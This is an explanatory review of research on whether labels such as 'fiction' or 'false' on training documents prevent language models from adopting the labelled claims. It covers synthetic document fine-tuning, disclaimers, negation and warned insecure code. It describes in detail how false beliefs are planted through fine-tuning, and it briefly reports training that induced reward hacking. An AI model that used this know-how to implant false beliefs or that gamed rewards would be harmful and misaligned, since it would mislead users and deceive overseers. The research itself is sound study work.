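# Whether fiction-labelled training documents still change a language model's factual beliefs

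## How models take facts from training text, and how belief is measured

Language models acquire most of their factual knowledge from text, and a good deal of that text carries a sign that its content is not fact, such as the word "novel" on a title page, the footer of a satire site, or a warning that a claim is false. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of articles in which professional bakers set their ovens to 450°F for cakes, each headed "this is fiction". A user who knows nothing of the articles later asks the model how hot the oven should be for a cake. The answer should still be 350°F, the usual figure, if training took account of the heading, but it will be 450°F if the model learned the content and ignored the label.

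Whether a label keeps fictional or false content out of a model's factual answers matters in practice. Developers train models on text collections that contain novels, fan fiction and satire. Safety researchers also write false documents on purpose, for example to obscure a model's dangerous knowledge with harmless errors.

### From text to weights

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For any sequence it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix how it computes, so that the token that really did come next in the training text gets a higher probability. For a document of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

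L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This formula has no term for whether the text is true. When an article contains the words "set the oven to 450", the loss falls if the model gives "450" a higher probability at that point, whether the text is a textbook or a joke. A heading such as "this is fiction" only adds earlier tokens on which the prediction can depend. The model can therefore lower its loss on the labelled articles equally well by learning that "450" follows when the heading is present or by learning that it follows with or without the heading.

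Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which developers apply this procedure to a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it, for example, to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Researchers studying the effects of labelled documents normally use fine-tuning, because pretraining costs far more.

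LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the model then computes with W + BA. The rank r sets the size of the add-on. For a square matrix of 8,192 rows, W holds about 67 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 64 holds about one million. A much smaller add-on can be enough to implant a false belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how deeply models take in planted facts, normally used rank 64, but got strong results even at rank 1 when training made ten passes over the documents instead of one.

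A model can also take in a text without any training, when someone puts the text into its prompt. The model then has the whole text "in context", including any label, while it computes an answer, and the effect ends with the conversation. After training on a text, the model no longer has the document when a user asks a question, only the changes that training made to its weights. The problem with labels stems from this difference. Slocum and colleagues observed that a model easily spots a disclaimer when someone asks it directly whether the document is trustworthy. But the model may not use that ability while it trains on the document.

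What a model learns in training can change its behaviour as well as its factual answers. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied the effect of training on documents about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The documents discussed a tendency of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reward hack, but none demonstrated it. Training on them could still increase or decrease reward hacking. The team presents the work as preliminary.

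### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant a chosen fact in a model through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which means fine-tuning it on many machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. The method comes from *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study that extended the document pipelines of earlier alignment research. Slocum and colleagues adapted the method, and most of what is known about disclaimers on false documents is based on their version.

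They begin with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. One of their false claims is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Its universe context includes a 2018 discovery by a Dr. Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million retail trades, brain scans that reveal the mechanism, and a Swiss hedge fund that profits from it. Such detail makes the claim easier to believe. It also answers questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether the length of the year changes if gravity weakens with the cube of distance, or whether some other mechanism preserves it.

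A language model then writes the documents. It lists types of document in which the claim might appear, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, works out specific ideas for each type, drafts the documents, and then criticises and revises each draft. Wang and colleagues, who introduced this revision step, at first credited it with a large increase in belief. In June 2025 they reported that, because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had never received the universe context, and revision had been repairing the resulting inconsistencies. With the bug fixed, revision has a smaller benefit. Slocum and colleagues later examined the changes made by revision separately. They found that agreement with the universe context and direct statement of the claim raised belief substantially, while realism mattered much less.

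Next comes the tag. Every synthetic document starts with the same string, the word "DOCTAG" in angle brackets, and the researchers mask it. Loss masking leaves chosen tokens out of the training objective, so that the model processes them but gets no training to produce them. In the formula it amounts to a switch mₜ on each term, which is 0 for the tokens of the tag and 1 for the rest:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

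The researchers then mix 40,000 tagged documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4, a public collection of web text.

Both measures address a side effect of training on the synthetic documents alone, which is that the model tends to bring up the planted subject where it is irrelevant. One planted claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous backing for its approval. An example of the side effect is a reply about careers in healthcare policy that turns to Relyvrio. With the masked tag, the model learns to produce such material after the tag, and since users' questions do not contain the tag, it brings up the subject less often. Slocum and colleagues found that this reduced belief only slightly, and the model still answered direct questions in line with the planted claim. A prefix can evidently control when a model raises a subject without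 controlling what it answers about it. However, the tag has no meaning of its own, so the result does not settle what a heading with the word "fiction" would do.

In the last step, training, most of the experiments used LoRA and the ordinary next-token loss to teach Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, one claim at a time. The documents are about 500 tokens each and total 20 million tokens per claim. Generating them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, cost about $80 per claim. The trained model's answers typically begin to favor the false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Belief in the more plausible claims, as measured by direct questions, is already high at 10,000 documents, while belief in the least plausible ones keeps rising with more.

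### Four classes of claim

How readily a model adopts a claim depends heavily on how believable the claim was to begin with, so Slocum and colleagues divided their 24 false claims into four classes.

The easiest claims concern events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Nothing the model has learned contradicts the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of states in January 2025, for example. False claims about events before the cutoff contradict the training data but remain conceivable, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. "Subtle" claims are technical falsehoods that sound right until someone inspects them, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Egregious claims plainly contradict basic knowledge of the world. One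 example is the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, when it actually follows an inverse square law.

The boundaries between classes are a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues, who used three classes and no "subtle" one, counted the 450°F cake as egregious, along with the claim that the results of arithmetic depend on geographic location. Few readers would find those two equally absurd. Slocum and colleagues wanted a less subjective measure and compared two, both taken from the model before fine-tuning. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, only weakly predicted how successfully the claim could be planted. The probability it assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions was a much better predictor, accounting for roughly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests (r² near 0.6). When a frame marker seems to work on an absurd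 claim, part of the effect may therefore be due to the claim's absurdity.

### Belief rate

Researchers test whether fine-tuning worked by questioning the model and calculating its belief rate, the share of its answers that treat the trained claim as true. In the open-ended test that Slocum and colleagues use, a second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judges whether each answer better fits the false claim or the true fact, and ambiguous answers don't count. If F answers fit the false claim and T fit the true fact, the belief rate is F / (F + T). In a hypothetical example, a model that gives 60 answers for the false 450°F, 20 for the true 350°F and 20 that leave the temperature open has a belief rate of 75 per cent rather than 60, because the calculation leaves out the 20 ambiguous answers.

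Whether a belief rate counts all questions or only the answered ones matters most for recent events, because chat models often decline to discuss anything after their cutoff. The fine-tuned model declined about 20 per cent of such questions and the original model about half, and the published rates cover only the questions each model answered. A belief rate is also informative only when compared with the same model's rate before fine-tuning, because that rate can already be high. For recent events, the researchers picked surprising real developments, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version, in which the event never happened, was the more likely guess.

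It also depends on the form of the question. Wang and colleagues used four:

- multiple-choice questions about details of the planted story;
- multiple-choice questions that set the false claim against the true fact;
- open questions on the subject;
- a comparison in which the model gets the full description of both the true and the false world and has to reason about which is more likely real.

Comparing a true and a false description side by side is the most stringent test of belief, because it draws attention to the possibility that something is fake. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents about inverse cube gravity applied the cube law when solving a physics problem, but identified it as false when given both descriptions. A single figure for "belief" would hide this difference, and figures from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same kind of questions.

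Wang and colleagues define belief loosely, as behaviour consistent with a fact across a wide range of contexts, and leave open whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that plays the role of a believer. This objection is especially relevant to fiction labels, because a model that had only learned to keep up the story would give the same answers as one that believed it. Slocum and colleagues try to address the objection with tests of what they call belief depth, which examine whether the model uses the claim indirectly, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and how it represents the claim internally.

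### Kinds of frame marker

A frame marker is any wording in a training document that presents the content as fictional, hypothetical, false or doubtful. Frame markers vary widely, so a finding about one kind may not hold for the others. The examples below are illustrations based on the cake claim.

| Kind | Where it stands | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Before the text | "The following article is fiction." |
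| Closing note | After the text | "The article above is invented. Bakers use 350°F." |
| Sentence-by-sentence warning | Next to each claim | "The next sentence is false. Bakers set the oven to 450°F." |
| Local negation | Inside the sentence that makes the claim | "Bakers do not set the oven to 450°F." |
| Instruction to pretend | Usually in a prompt, before the model's answers | "Cakes do not bake at 450°F, but answer as if they did." |
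| Source tag | Before the text, on everything from one origin | The name of a website, or an arbitrary code |

A heading, a closing note and a sentence-by-sentence warning all leave the claim itself intact, so training still teaches the model to predict the words "bakers set the oven to 450°F". A closing note also comes too late to affect the prediction of the claim if the model predicts from left to right. Local negation changes the sentence, so the model no longer practises producing the bare assertion. An instruction to pretend tells the model to act on the false content under a stated pretence. A source tag need not describe the content at all, and a model could learn how reliable the tagged source is only from other documents that carry the tag.

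Slocum and colleagues tried several of these devices. The plainest was a one-line heading stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer preamble also listed which parts of the story were untrue, and a more conspicuous heading attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". In another version, an instruction told the model that a set of facts was false but that it must pretend they were true. When the researchers used this instruction in training conversations, they removed it before testing the model.

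Markers differ in meaning as well as position. "This is false" denies the claims that follow, but "This is fiction" does not, since a novel set in Paris may get every street name right. A model that ignored everything in novels would lose this true information along with the invented material. Ideally, a model trained on a novel labelled as fiction would learn the street names without treating the plot as fact.

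The evidence on how such markers affect training has led to three views. The first is that labels do little, so a model trained on labelled falsehoods answers much as if the labels were absent, unless the claims are absurd. The second is that frames work, so false content that a model produces under an explicit instruction, such as one to pretend, stays out of its ordinary answers. The third is that models can learn which labels to trust, so a label has more effect once the training data have shown that text under it is reliable or unreliable.

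## The view that labels do little, from disclaimers on false documents

Part of the support for the view that labels do little comes from an experiment designed to test something else. Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether synthetic document fine-tuning would still work on future models with more situational awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise whether it is in training, under evaluation or in ordinary use. A model with enough situational awareness might notice that its training documents were fabricated, and then ignore them or repeat their claims without believing them. The researchers imitated this situation by stating in the documents that they were fabricated. The warning's lack of effect suited the researchers because it meant that the method was hard to disrupt, but it is a problem for a developer who relies on a label to keep false content out of a model's answers.

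### Warnings on documents

The plainest warning was the one-line heading that described each document as synthetic and deceptive. The researchers trained a model on the labelled documents, questioned it about the claim, and compared its answers with those of a model trained on documents without the heading. They used open questions, multiple-choice questions and the side-by-side comparison. The claims came from three of the four classes, leaving out events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

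The warning heading lowered belief in egregious claims, such as the claim that honeybees fly faster than 80 miles per hour to defend their colony. It had little or no effect on subtle claims or on false events before the cutoff, and models trained with and without the warning gave much the same answers about them. In one of these false events, the synthetic documents report that a Kansas constitutional amendment removing protections for abortion rights passed by 52 to 48 per cent in August 2022, when voters actually rejected it. Slocum and colleagues published the comparison in bar charts and prose, without a table of figures, so only the rough size of each effect is clear.

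The heading did not specify which parts of a document were false. An article about Roman concrete contains many true sentences, so a model could accept the heading and still not reject the false ones. The longer preamble summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts, but belief in the plausible claims still hardly changed. A detailed correction in front of the text was evidently not enough. However, each summary also repeated the false story, which may have cancelled some effect of the correction.

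A model might also give little weight to one sober sentence at the top of a 500-token article, so the researchers tried the "Makebelievistan" heading, which is hard to overlook. It did not reduce belief outside the egregious class either. The stranger wording should have helped if the plain heading had failed only because it was inconspicuous. All three warnings appeared only once, at the top, so the comparison does not test warnings repeated throughout a document.

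### Warnings in conversations

Developers train chat models on conversations as well as documents, and a model might be more critical of false content in conversations. To test this, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write conversations that support a false claim, in steps similar to those for the documents. In one, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reliable reading on cake baking. The assistant presents 450°F as the established professional standard and lists a well-known baking textbook in support.

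Fine-tuning on conversations normally masks the user's message, so the model learns to produce only the assistant's reply. The planted belief was weaker with this masking. When the researchers trained on both sides of the conversation, the belief was as strong as with documents, and they used this setup to test warnings.

The warning appeared at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. In both places it lowered belief in egregious claims but had no effect on more plausible ones. It worked slightly better in the user's message.

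In the version with the warning in the reply, the model was trained on answers that opened with a notice that the information was false and then gave the information. It went on to give the plausible false claims in ordinary answers. This is the more surprising of the two results, because the model might have been expected to learn to give the false content only after the notice. Training in conversation format does not always have this result, since an instruction to pretend, used in the same format, kept the claims out of ordinary answers.

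### Why a warning helps with absurd claims

The obvious explanation for the difference between classes is that a warning works when it is consistent with what the model learned in pretraining. The model learned a great deal about gravity and cake baking, and a note that the document is false reinforces that knowledge. It learned less about the chemistry of Roman concrete, so it has no strong alternative to the document's claims.

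A second explanation is that egregious claims are harder to plant, so anything that weakens training will affect them before the others, even if the warning does not interact with the model's knowledge. In a separate test without warnings, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed but replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000, repeated many times. Belief in the plausible claims did not fall. But on open questions about one egregious claim, that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code, belief fell from 80 to 50 per cent. The disclaimers had produced the same pattern across classes of claim.

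A little arithmetic shows how one and the same effect could look large for one class and negligible for another. Let p be the probability that the model gives the false answer, and suppose that a warning lowers the log-odds of that answer, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.5 for every claim. The figures are invented for illustration:

| Belief without the warning | Log-odds | Log-odds with the warning | Belief with the warning |
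|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3.9 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 60% | 0.4 | −1.1 | 25% |

The warning is equally strong in both rows, but belief falls by 6 points in one and by 35 in the other. If this account is right, labels have some effect on every claim, but the training in these experiments was too heavy for the effect to show on plausible ones.

One result counts against the explanation that disclaimers weaken every belief but a ceiling hides the effect on plausible claims. Belief measured by the side-by-side comparison kept rising as the number of documents grew, which suggests that it was further from its ceiling than belief measured by open questions. If disclaimers weakened every belief, this measure should have fallen for plausible claims too, but Slocum and colleagues report no reduction outside the egregious class. A better test would add disclaimers to a much smaller set of documents, while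 belief in plausible claims is still forming. The researchers varied the number of documents only without disclaimers.

Part of the drop in belief for egregious claims may also come from having a heading, whatever its wording. When the researchers left the standard method's meaningless tag unmasked, belief fell, especially in the side-by-side comparison and on questions about a claim's consequences. In describing the disclaimer tests on documents, they do not say whether they masked the disclaimers. If they did not, some of the drop could come from having any unmasked opening line, and less of it from the warning's meaning.

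### Recognising a false document and learning from it

When asked, the model identified labelled documents as false, so these results were not caused by a failure to understand the warnings. The researchers suggest that the model may not use this ability during training, or that it may detect that a document is false and learn its content anyway.

Having the model assess each document before learning from it might help if the model does not otherwise use its ability to recognise false content during training, but would achieve little if the model already recognises the content as false and absorbs it anyway. The disclaimer tests cannot show which reading is correct, because they measure the model's answers after training and not what it computes while reading a document during training.

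Slocum and colleagues asked models to rate how realistic each document looked in a sample of 40 synthetic documents. The original Llama model, before any fine-tuning, rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often almost as synthetic as documents that carried an explicit warning. It still adopted the claims when trained on the documents. This agrees with the finding that the realism of the documents matters little. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them also had no strong effect.

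The same ratings also weaken the comparison between labelled and unlabelled documents. If the model could already recognise the unlabelled documents as synthetic, the warning added little information, and a small effect is less surprising. The warning did add that the documents were false, which "synthetic" does not imply. A fairer test would use documents that look genuine apart from the label, so that only the label would indicate that they are not.

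Fine-tuning models on a claim also raised their realism ratings for documents about it. For two of the more plausible claims, the Kansas vote and the approval of the ALS drug Relyvrio, the fine-tuned models rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A model's rating of a document therefore depends partly on whether the model accepts what the document reports. If this shift happens during training, the model is already less likely to doubt the later documents. The ratings were taken before and after training, so they do not show when the shift occurs.

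The researchers also tested whether models could report what they had been trained on. They told models that their recent fine-tuning had contained false information and asked what it might be. Models trained on synthetic documents alone sometimes named the planted subject, but they did so about as often when the researchers described the information as true. The subject had become prominent in their answers, with no sign that they had stored it as false. Mixing in web pages and adding the masked tag removed almost all of this ability. The documents in this test had no disclaimers. Asking the same questions of models trained on labelled documents could show whether they retain anything of the warning itself.

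### Knowing about the method

A warning on a document applies only to that document. A model might be less likely to adopt false claims if it had already learned that developers plant false beliefs by training on fabricated text. Slocum and colleagues tested this with the post in which Wang and colleagues had introduced the method. They removed its references to the specific claims used in testing, trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the rest, and then trained it on the false documents. This order imitates the case of a future model whose pretraining data already describes the technique when someone applies it.

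The model adopted the false claims as readily as one without this preparation. In another version, the researchers took a model that already held a planted belief and put the text of the post into its system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. This version is less realistic, but it ensures that the model had the information when it answered. It did not reduce belief either. This experiment covered all four classes of claim, and knowledge of the method made no difference even for the egregious claims, although a direct warning on the documents did weaken belief in those.

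A possible reason is that a model can learn about a technique without being able to detect its use. The post explains that fabricated documents exist but, unlike a disclaimer, does not identify any particular article as fabricated. The result bears on fiction only indirectly, but it suggests that a model will not discount invented text merely because its training data explain that people invent things.

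### How far the result extends

At most, these experiments show that when Llama 3.3 70B trains on tens of thousands of documents that assert one plausible false claim, a notice at the top of each document that its content is false does not prevent the model from stating the claim as fact. This refutes the assumption that a model always learns from a document in keeping with its label. It does not show that labels have no effect, because belief in the egregious claims did fall.

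The disclaimer tests used few claims. Their description gives no count, but the paper's full set contains nine egregious claims, five subtle ones and five false events before the cutoff, and several of its side experiments used only two from each class. With so few claims, differences between them could hide a modest effect of the warnings.

The choice of model is another limit. Slocum and colleagues developed their method by repeated trials on Llama 3 70B, and they acknowledge that its high belief rates may partly reflect this. They also planted claims without disclaimers in other families of open models, from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and larger models adopted the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable family in the study, the largest model also adopted the claims most strongly. Greater capability therefore did not protect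 models against unlabelled false documents, but these tests do not show whether it makes them more responsive to labels. The researchers accept that future models with more situational awareness could in principle resist planted claims.

The training was also unusually concentrated. Half of the documents in the mixture were written to support a single claim directly and consistently. A novel in a large training corpus, by contrast, may mention an invented fact a few times among billions of unrelated sentences. A label might work better against such light exposure, or it might be unnecessary because the model would hardly learn the invented fact.

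Finally, the warnings used the words "false" and "fake", not "fiction". In one respect this makes the result stronger, since calling a document false should discourage belief more than a label that leaves open which parts are true. But "fiction" is a far more familiar label. Pretraining data contain many novels and stories identified as fiction, and presumably very few articles with a notice that someone wrote them to deceive a language model. Real fiction also differs from factual writing in its dialogue, its narration and the kinds of events it describes, whereas the documents in these experiments were still written as news reports, textbooks or academic papers.

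## The view that labels do little, from claims marked fictional or negated

Slocum and colleagues mostly put their warnings at the top of a text and left the false sentences below unchanged. Other researchers have tied the marker more closely to the content, with a warning around each piece of bad code, the word "not" inside a claim, or a correction beside each falsehood. These experiments help show whether the disclaimers failed because of their placement and wording or because of a more general problem with training on marked content. Only one of the experiments includes any fiction, and it does not label factual claims as fictional, so they provide evidence about fiction labels only by analogy.

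### Code marked "do not use"

Programming tutorials often show insecure code as an example of what to avoid. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested what a language model learns from such code. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on five training sets. The first presented vulnerable code as correct, and the second wrapped it in warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". The third described the vulnerabilities in prose without showing any code. The fourth mentioned them only in passing, such as in news about security breaches and fiction about hacking. The fifth, the control, contained only secure code.

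Enkhbayar then asked for programs where a vulnerability could plausibly appear, such as database queries and login systems, and counted how many outputs contained one.

| Training material | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs with the warning's wording |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
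| Prose descriptions without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions in news and fiction | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The model trained with warnings still wrote vulnerable code 76.7 per cent of the time, against 16.7 per cent for the untrained model, so the warnings plainly failed to prevent it. It is less certain that they had no effect. Enkhbayar calls the rates with and without warnings statistically indistinguishable, but the sample may have been too small to reveal a moderate benefit. All the rates of vulnerable code are multiples of one thirtieth, which would fit 30 outputs per condition. If that was the sample size, the 95 per cent interval for the benefit of the warnings runs from about −13 to +27 percentage points.

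The same caution applies to the row that includes fiction. With 30 outputs, the difference between 23.3 and 16.7 per cent is two programs. That training set also mixed fiction with news and contained no vulnerable code for the model to copy, so the result is weak evidence of how a fiction label affects the text beneath it.

The last column shows that the model trained on code with warnings reproduced the warning in every output, so it had not discarded the label. Enkhbayar's interpretation is that it learned a template in which a warning comes first and vulnerable code follows. Insecure code under the words "DO NOT USE" is an unhelpful answer, but it is not the same answer as the code without comment. Likewise, a model that replied "The following is false: bakers set the oven to 450°F" would be repeating the claim without asserting it. A count of outputs that contain the bad content does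 not distinguish between outputs with and without such a label.

It is also odd that the warning appeared every time. Enkhbayar describes the warned code as a small part of a mixture with clean code, so the model might be expected to write clean code without a warning at least occasionally. Perhaps the test requests resembled the warned examples much more closely than the clean ones. If so, the experiment shows what happens when nearly all the relevant training examples are bad, and including more relevant clean examples might have changed the result.

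Writing code also differs from answering a factual question. Someone who asks for a database query has not asked whether the code is safe, and a model could have information about a flaw and still write code that contains it. One of Enkhbayar's tests supports this possibility. Of the 15 system prompts tried on the trained model, those that asked for secure code or for reasoning about security had no effect, but one that told the model its training might be compromised reduced vulnerable outputs to zero. Enkhbayar considers this prompt impractical because a developer would already need to know about the problem and the model might start refusing too much, but the result is hard to reconcile with the paper's broader conclusion that prompting fails and only changes to training help.

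### Whether the model represents the warning

To look for the reason, Enkhbayar examined a model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate "features", each of which tends to become active for a recognisable kind of content. The analysis used an existing set of features for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, rather than for the Llama model from the behavioural tests.

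One feature, associated with patterns of code execution, reached a strength of 150 to 180 when the model generated vulnerable code, with or without a warning, but stayed below 20 when the code was secure. Enkhbayar also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on vulnerable code without warnings. When the vulnerable code came with warnings, the probe still detected it with full confidence. Enkhbayar concludes from this that the model represents describing a vulnerability and performing it as the same thing.

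The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. The warned and unwarned texts both contain vulnerable code, so a feature that responds to such code should be active in both, even in a model that processed the warning correctly. Showing that the model has no separate representation of the warning would require searching for features that differ between the two texts and finding none.

Enkhbayar's intervention results have a similar gap. Switching off four of the features while the trained model wrote code left the rate of vulnerable outputs at 88 per cent. Switching off features during fine-tuning lowered the rate to zero, with a modest loss of general coding ability, so the features seem to matter for learning to write vulnerable code. But blocking them would presumably also stop a model from learning vulnerable code that carried no warning, so the intervention does not isolate the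 label's effect.

Penalising a model for producing text is a stronger signal than a warning, but the model can sometimes still learn the text from the penalised examples. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, showed passwords to Pythia-160M, a very small open model, only in examples where training gave it an incentive not to produce them. In one setup, the model then guessed the passwords 13 per cent more often than random guessing would. The effect is modest, and the setup was specially constructed.

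### "Not" inside the sentence

One might expect local negation to do better than a warning. Training on "Bakers do not set the oven to 450°F" raises this probability:

p("450" | "Bakers do not set the oven to")

An ordinary answer depends on a different one:

p("450" | "Bakers set the oven to")

The training may raise the second probability without targeting it directly, because the two contexts share most of their words and the model computes both probabilities with the same weights. The effect depends on how sharply the model distinguishes a sentence from its denial.

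Early language models often failed to distinguish statements from their negations. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested several models from that period, including BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence instead of continuing it. BERT's first choice for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" was "fly", with a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. It got some pairs right, suggesting Toyota as the owner of Lexus and Ferrari as a company that does not own Lexus. In general, though, the models seemed to choose words that often occur with the subject and to ignore the negation.

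One possible reason is that ordinary text contains few negated sentences. Kassner and Schütze removed this imbalance by training BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. The corpus described 200 invented subjects with 20 adjectives arranged in pairs of opposites, so a subject that "is good" also "is not bad". It included both kinds of sentence for 70 per cent of the subjects. For the rest it included only one kind, and the model had to infer the other.

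BERT reached an accuracy of 0.9 on the sentences it had trained on, both affirmative and negated, but only 0.2 on the ones it had to infer. It could evidently memorise a sentence including the "not", but it failed to infer what followed for the opposite form. A developer who writes "X did not win" into training data relies on that inference to stop the model from saying that X won.

*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) comes closer to the problem of labels because it measured how often a model confuses a fact with its negation. The researchers trained BERT on an artificial corpus that included random facts, some affirmative and some negated, about attributes that appeared nowhere else in it. They then tested the model's predictions with the negation added or removed. For 38 per cent of these facts, BERT tended to predict the same attribute with and without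 the "not", so after learning that an entity lacks an attribute, it might also state that the entity has it.

BERT did better with opposites in the same experiment. It learned that an entity described by one adjective is "not" the other. The researchers attributed this to the words occurring together, since they found no general understanding of negation. If larger models behave similarly, a denial that supplies the true alternative ("Bakers set the oven to 350°F, not 450°F") should work better than a bare denial, because it gives the model a competing answer to learn. This is a conjecture based on small models and artificial sentences.

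Larger models also had difficulties. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, and asked models whether each was true or false. The table gives examples of four kinds of sentence and each model's accuracy on each kind.

| Example | Correct answer | LLaMA 65B | Vicuna 13B | Flan-T5-xxl |
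|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds. | True | 96.3% | 83.1% | 86.1% |
| Bills are never part of birds. | False | 3.1% | 85.1% | 96.1% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies. | False | 1.3% | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies. | True | 99.3% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

LLaMA 65B, which was not trained to follow instructions, apparently answered "true" to almost everything. Vicuna and Flan-T5, which were, did well on the first three rows but very badly on the fourth. They seem to have treated a word like "never" as a sign that the sentence was false. The first three rows alone would have suggested that they understood negation. Fine-tuning on the dataset raised accuracy, but García-Ferrero and colleagues found that what the models learned about negation did not generalise well.

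These models are old, and their failure to process "never" correctly is poor evidence about newer systems. Interpreting a negation is also a different task from learning from one. Llama recognised disclaimers but still adopted the plausible claims beneath them. Similarly, after training on thousands of denials, a newer model may give the denied answer more often even if it interprets every denial correctly. The BERT experiments are useful mainly because two of them tested the model after it had trained on the negated sentences.

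Another option is to change the training objective. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) used unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of chosen words, whereas ordinary training only raises the probability of others. For an unwanted word with probability p, the usual form of the added loss is −log(1 − p), which grows as the model becomes more confident in that word. The resulting model, BERTNOT, scored 74.5 per cent on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences contain negation, compared with 65.5 for BERT. After fine-tuning on two much larger datasets for the same task, the advantage shrank to 1.8 points on one and 0.3 on the other. The researchers suspect that the heavier training made the model forget what it had learned about negation. If so, a developer who taught a model to respect denials early on could lose the benefit in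 later training.

### Corrections as the thing to be learned

When Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences as true or false, its accuracy on unseen sentences from the artificial corpus rose to 100 per cent. This training explicitly taught the model to label each sentence true or false, so it no longer had to infer from the wording that some sentences were false.

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, apply this idea to misinformation. They collected 1,611 false claims on politics, health and science from fact-checkers, marked each one as false and paired it with a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, so that the false claims made up 5 per cent of the examples. They then fine-tuned four open chat models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture.

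All four improved. Their average score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 40.1 to 52.5 per cent. On 200 false claims that were not in the training data, their rejection rate rose from 45.8 to 76.0 per cent. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2 per cent of false claims about health, 68.5 per cent of those about science and 61.8 per cent of those about politics, so part of the effect carried over to other subjects.

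Raza and colleagues describe an objective that rewards the correction and penalises repeating or endorsing the falsehood, so the model learns to reply to the claim. A document with a correction at the top still trains the model to assert the claim. This difference may explain why their result seems to contradict the finding that a detailed correction at the top of a document hardly reduced belief in plausible claims. The label may matter less than which words the model learns to generate.

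The experiment doesn't show how much the label contributes, because it has no version with the same claims unlabelled. It also compares the fine-tuned models with the original ones, and even the figures given for Mistral-7B at a dose of zero are those of the original model, so some of the gain could come from the 30,609 ordinary questions. Mistral's rejection rate was 64.5 per cent when false claims made up 2 per cent of the training data, 79.0 at 5 per cent and 85.0 at 20 per cent, which suggests that the false claims account for a good part of the gain. At the highest dose, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.4 to 55.2.

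Another difficulty is that the rejection test contains only false claims, so a model that had learned to call every claim false would get a perfect score. The paper names excessive refusal as a risk and leaves it to later work. The better TruthfulQA scores make wholesale rejection a less likely explanation, but they do not rule out a general shift towards suspicion.

Also, fact-checkers had already publicly refuted the falsehoods, so the models' pretraining data probably included many of the refutations. Such claims may behave more like those Slocum and colleagues call egregious, for which disclaimers also helped. A harder test would be to apply the same training to invented claims about which the model has no prior information, then ask it ordinary questions about them.

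### Corrections published after the error

Outside the laboratory, corrections are often published separately from the mistakes they correct. A legislature may publish a notice amending the wording of an earlier law, or a journal may retract a paper after thousands of copies have been made. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched four public training datasets for such cases. At least 124 officially corrected errors in EU law and at least 60 confirmed errors in Internet standards still appeared in their original form. One collection of scientific papers included about 12,200 retracted papers, 79 per cent of which did not mention the retraction.

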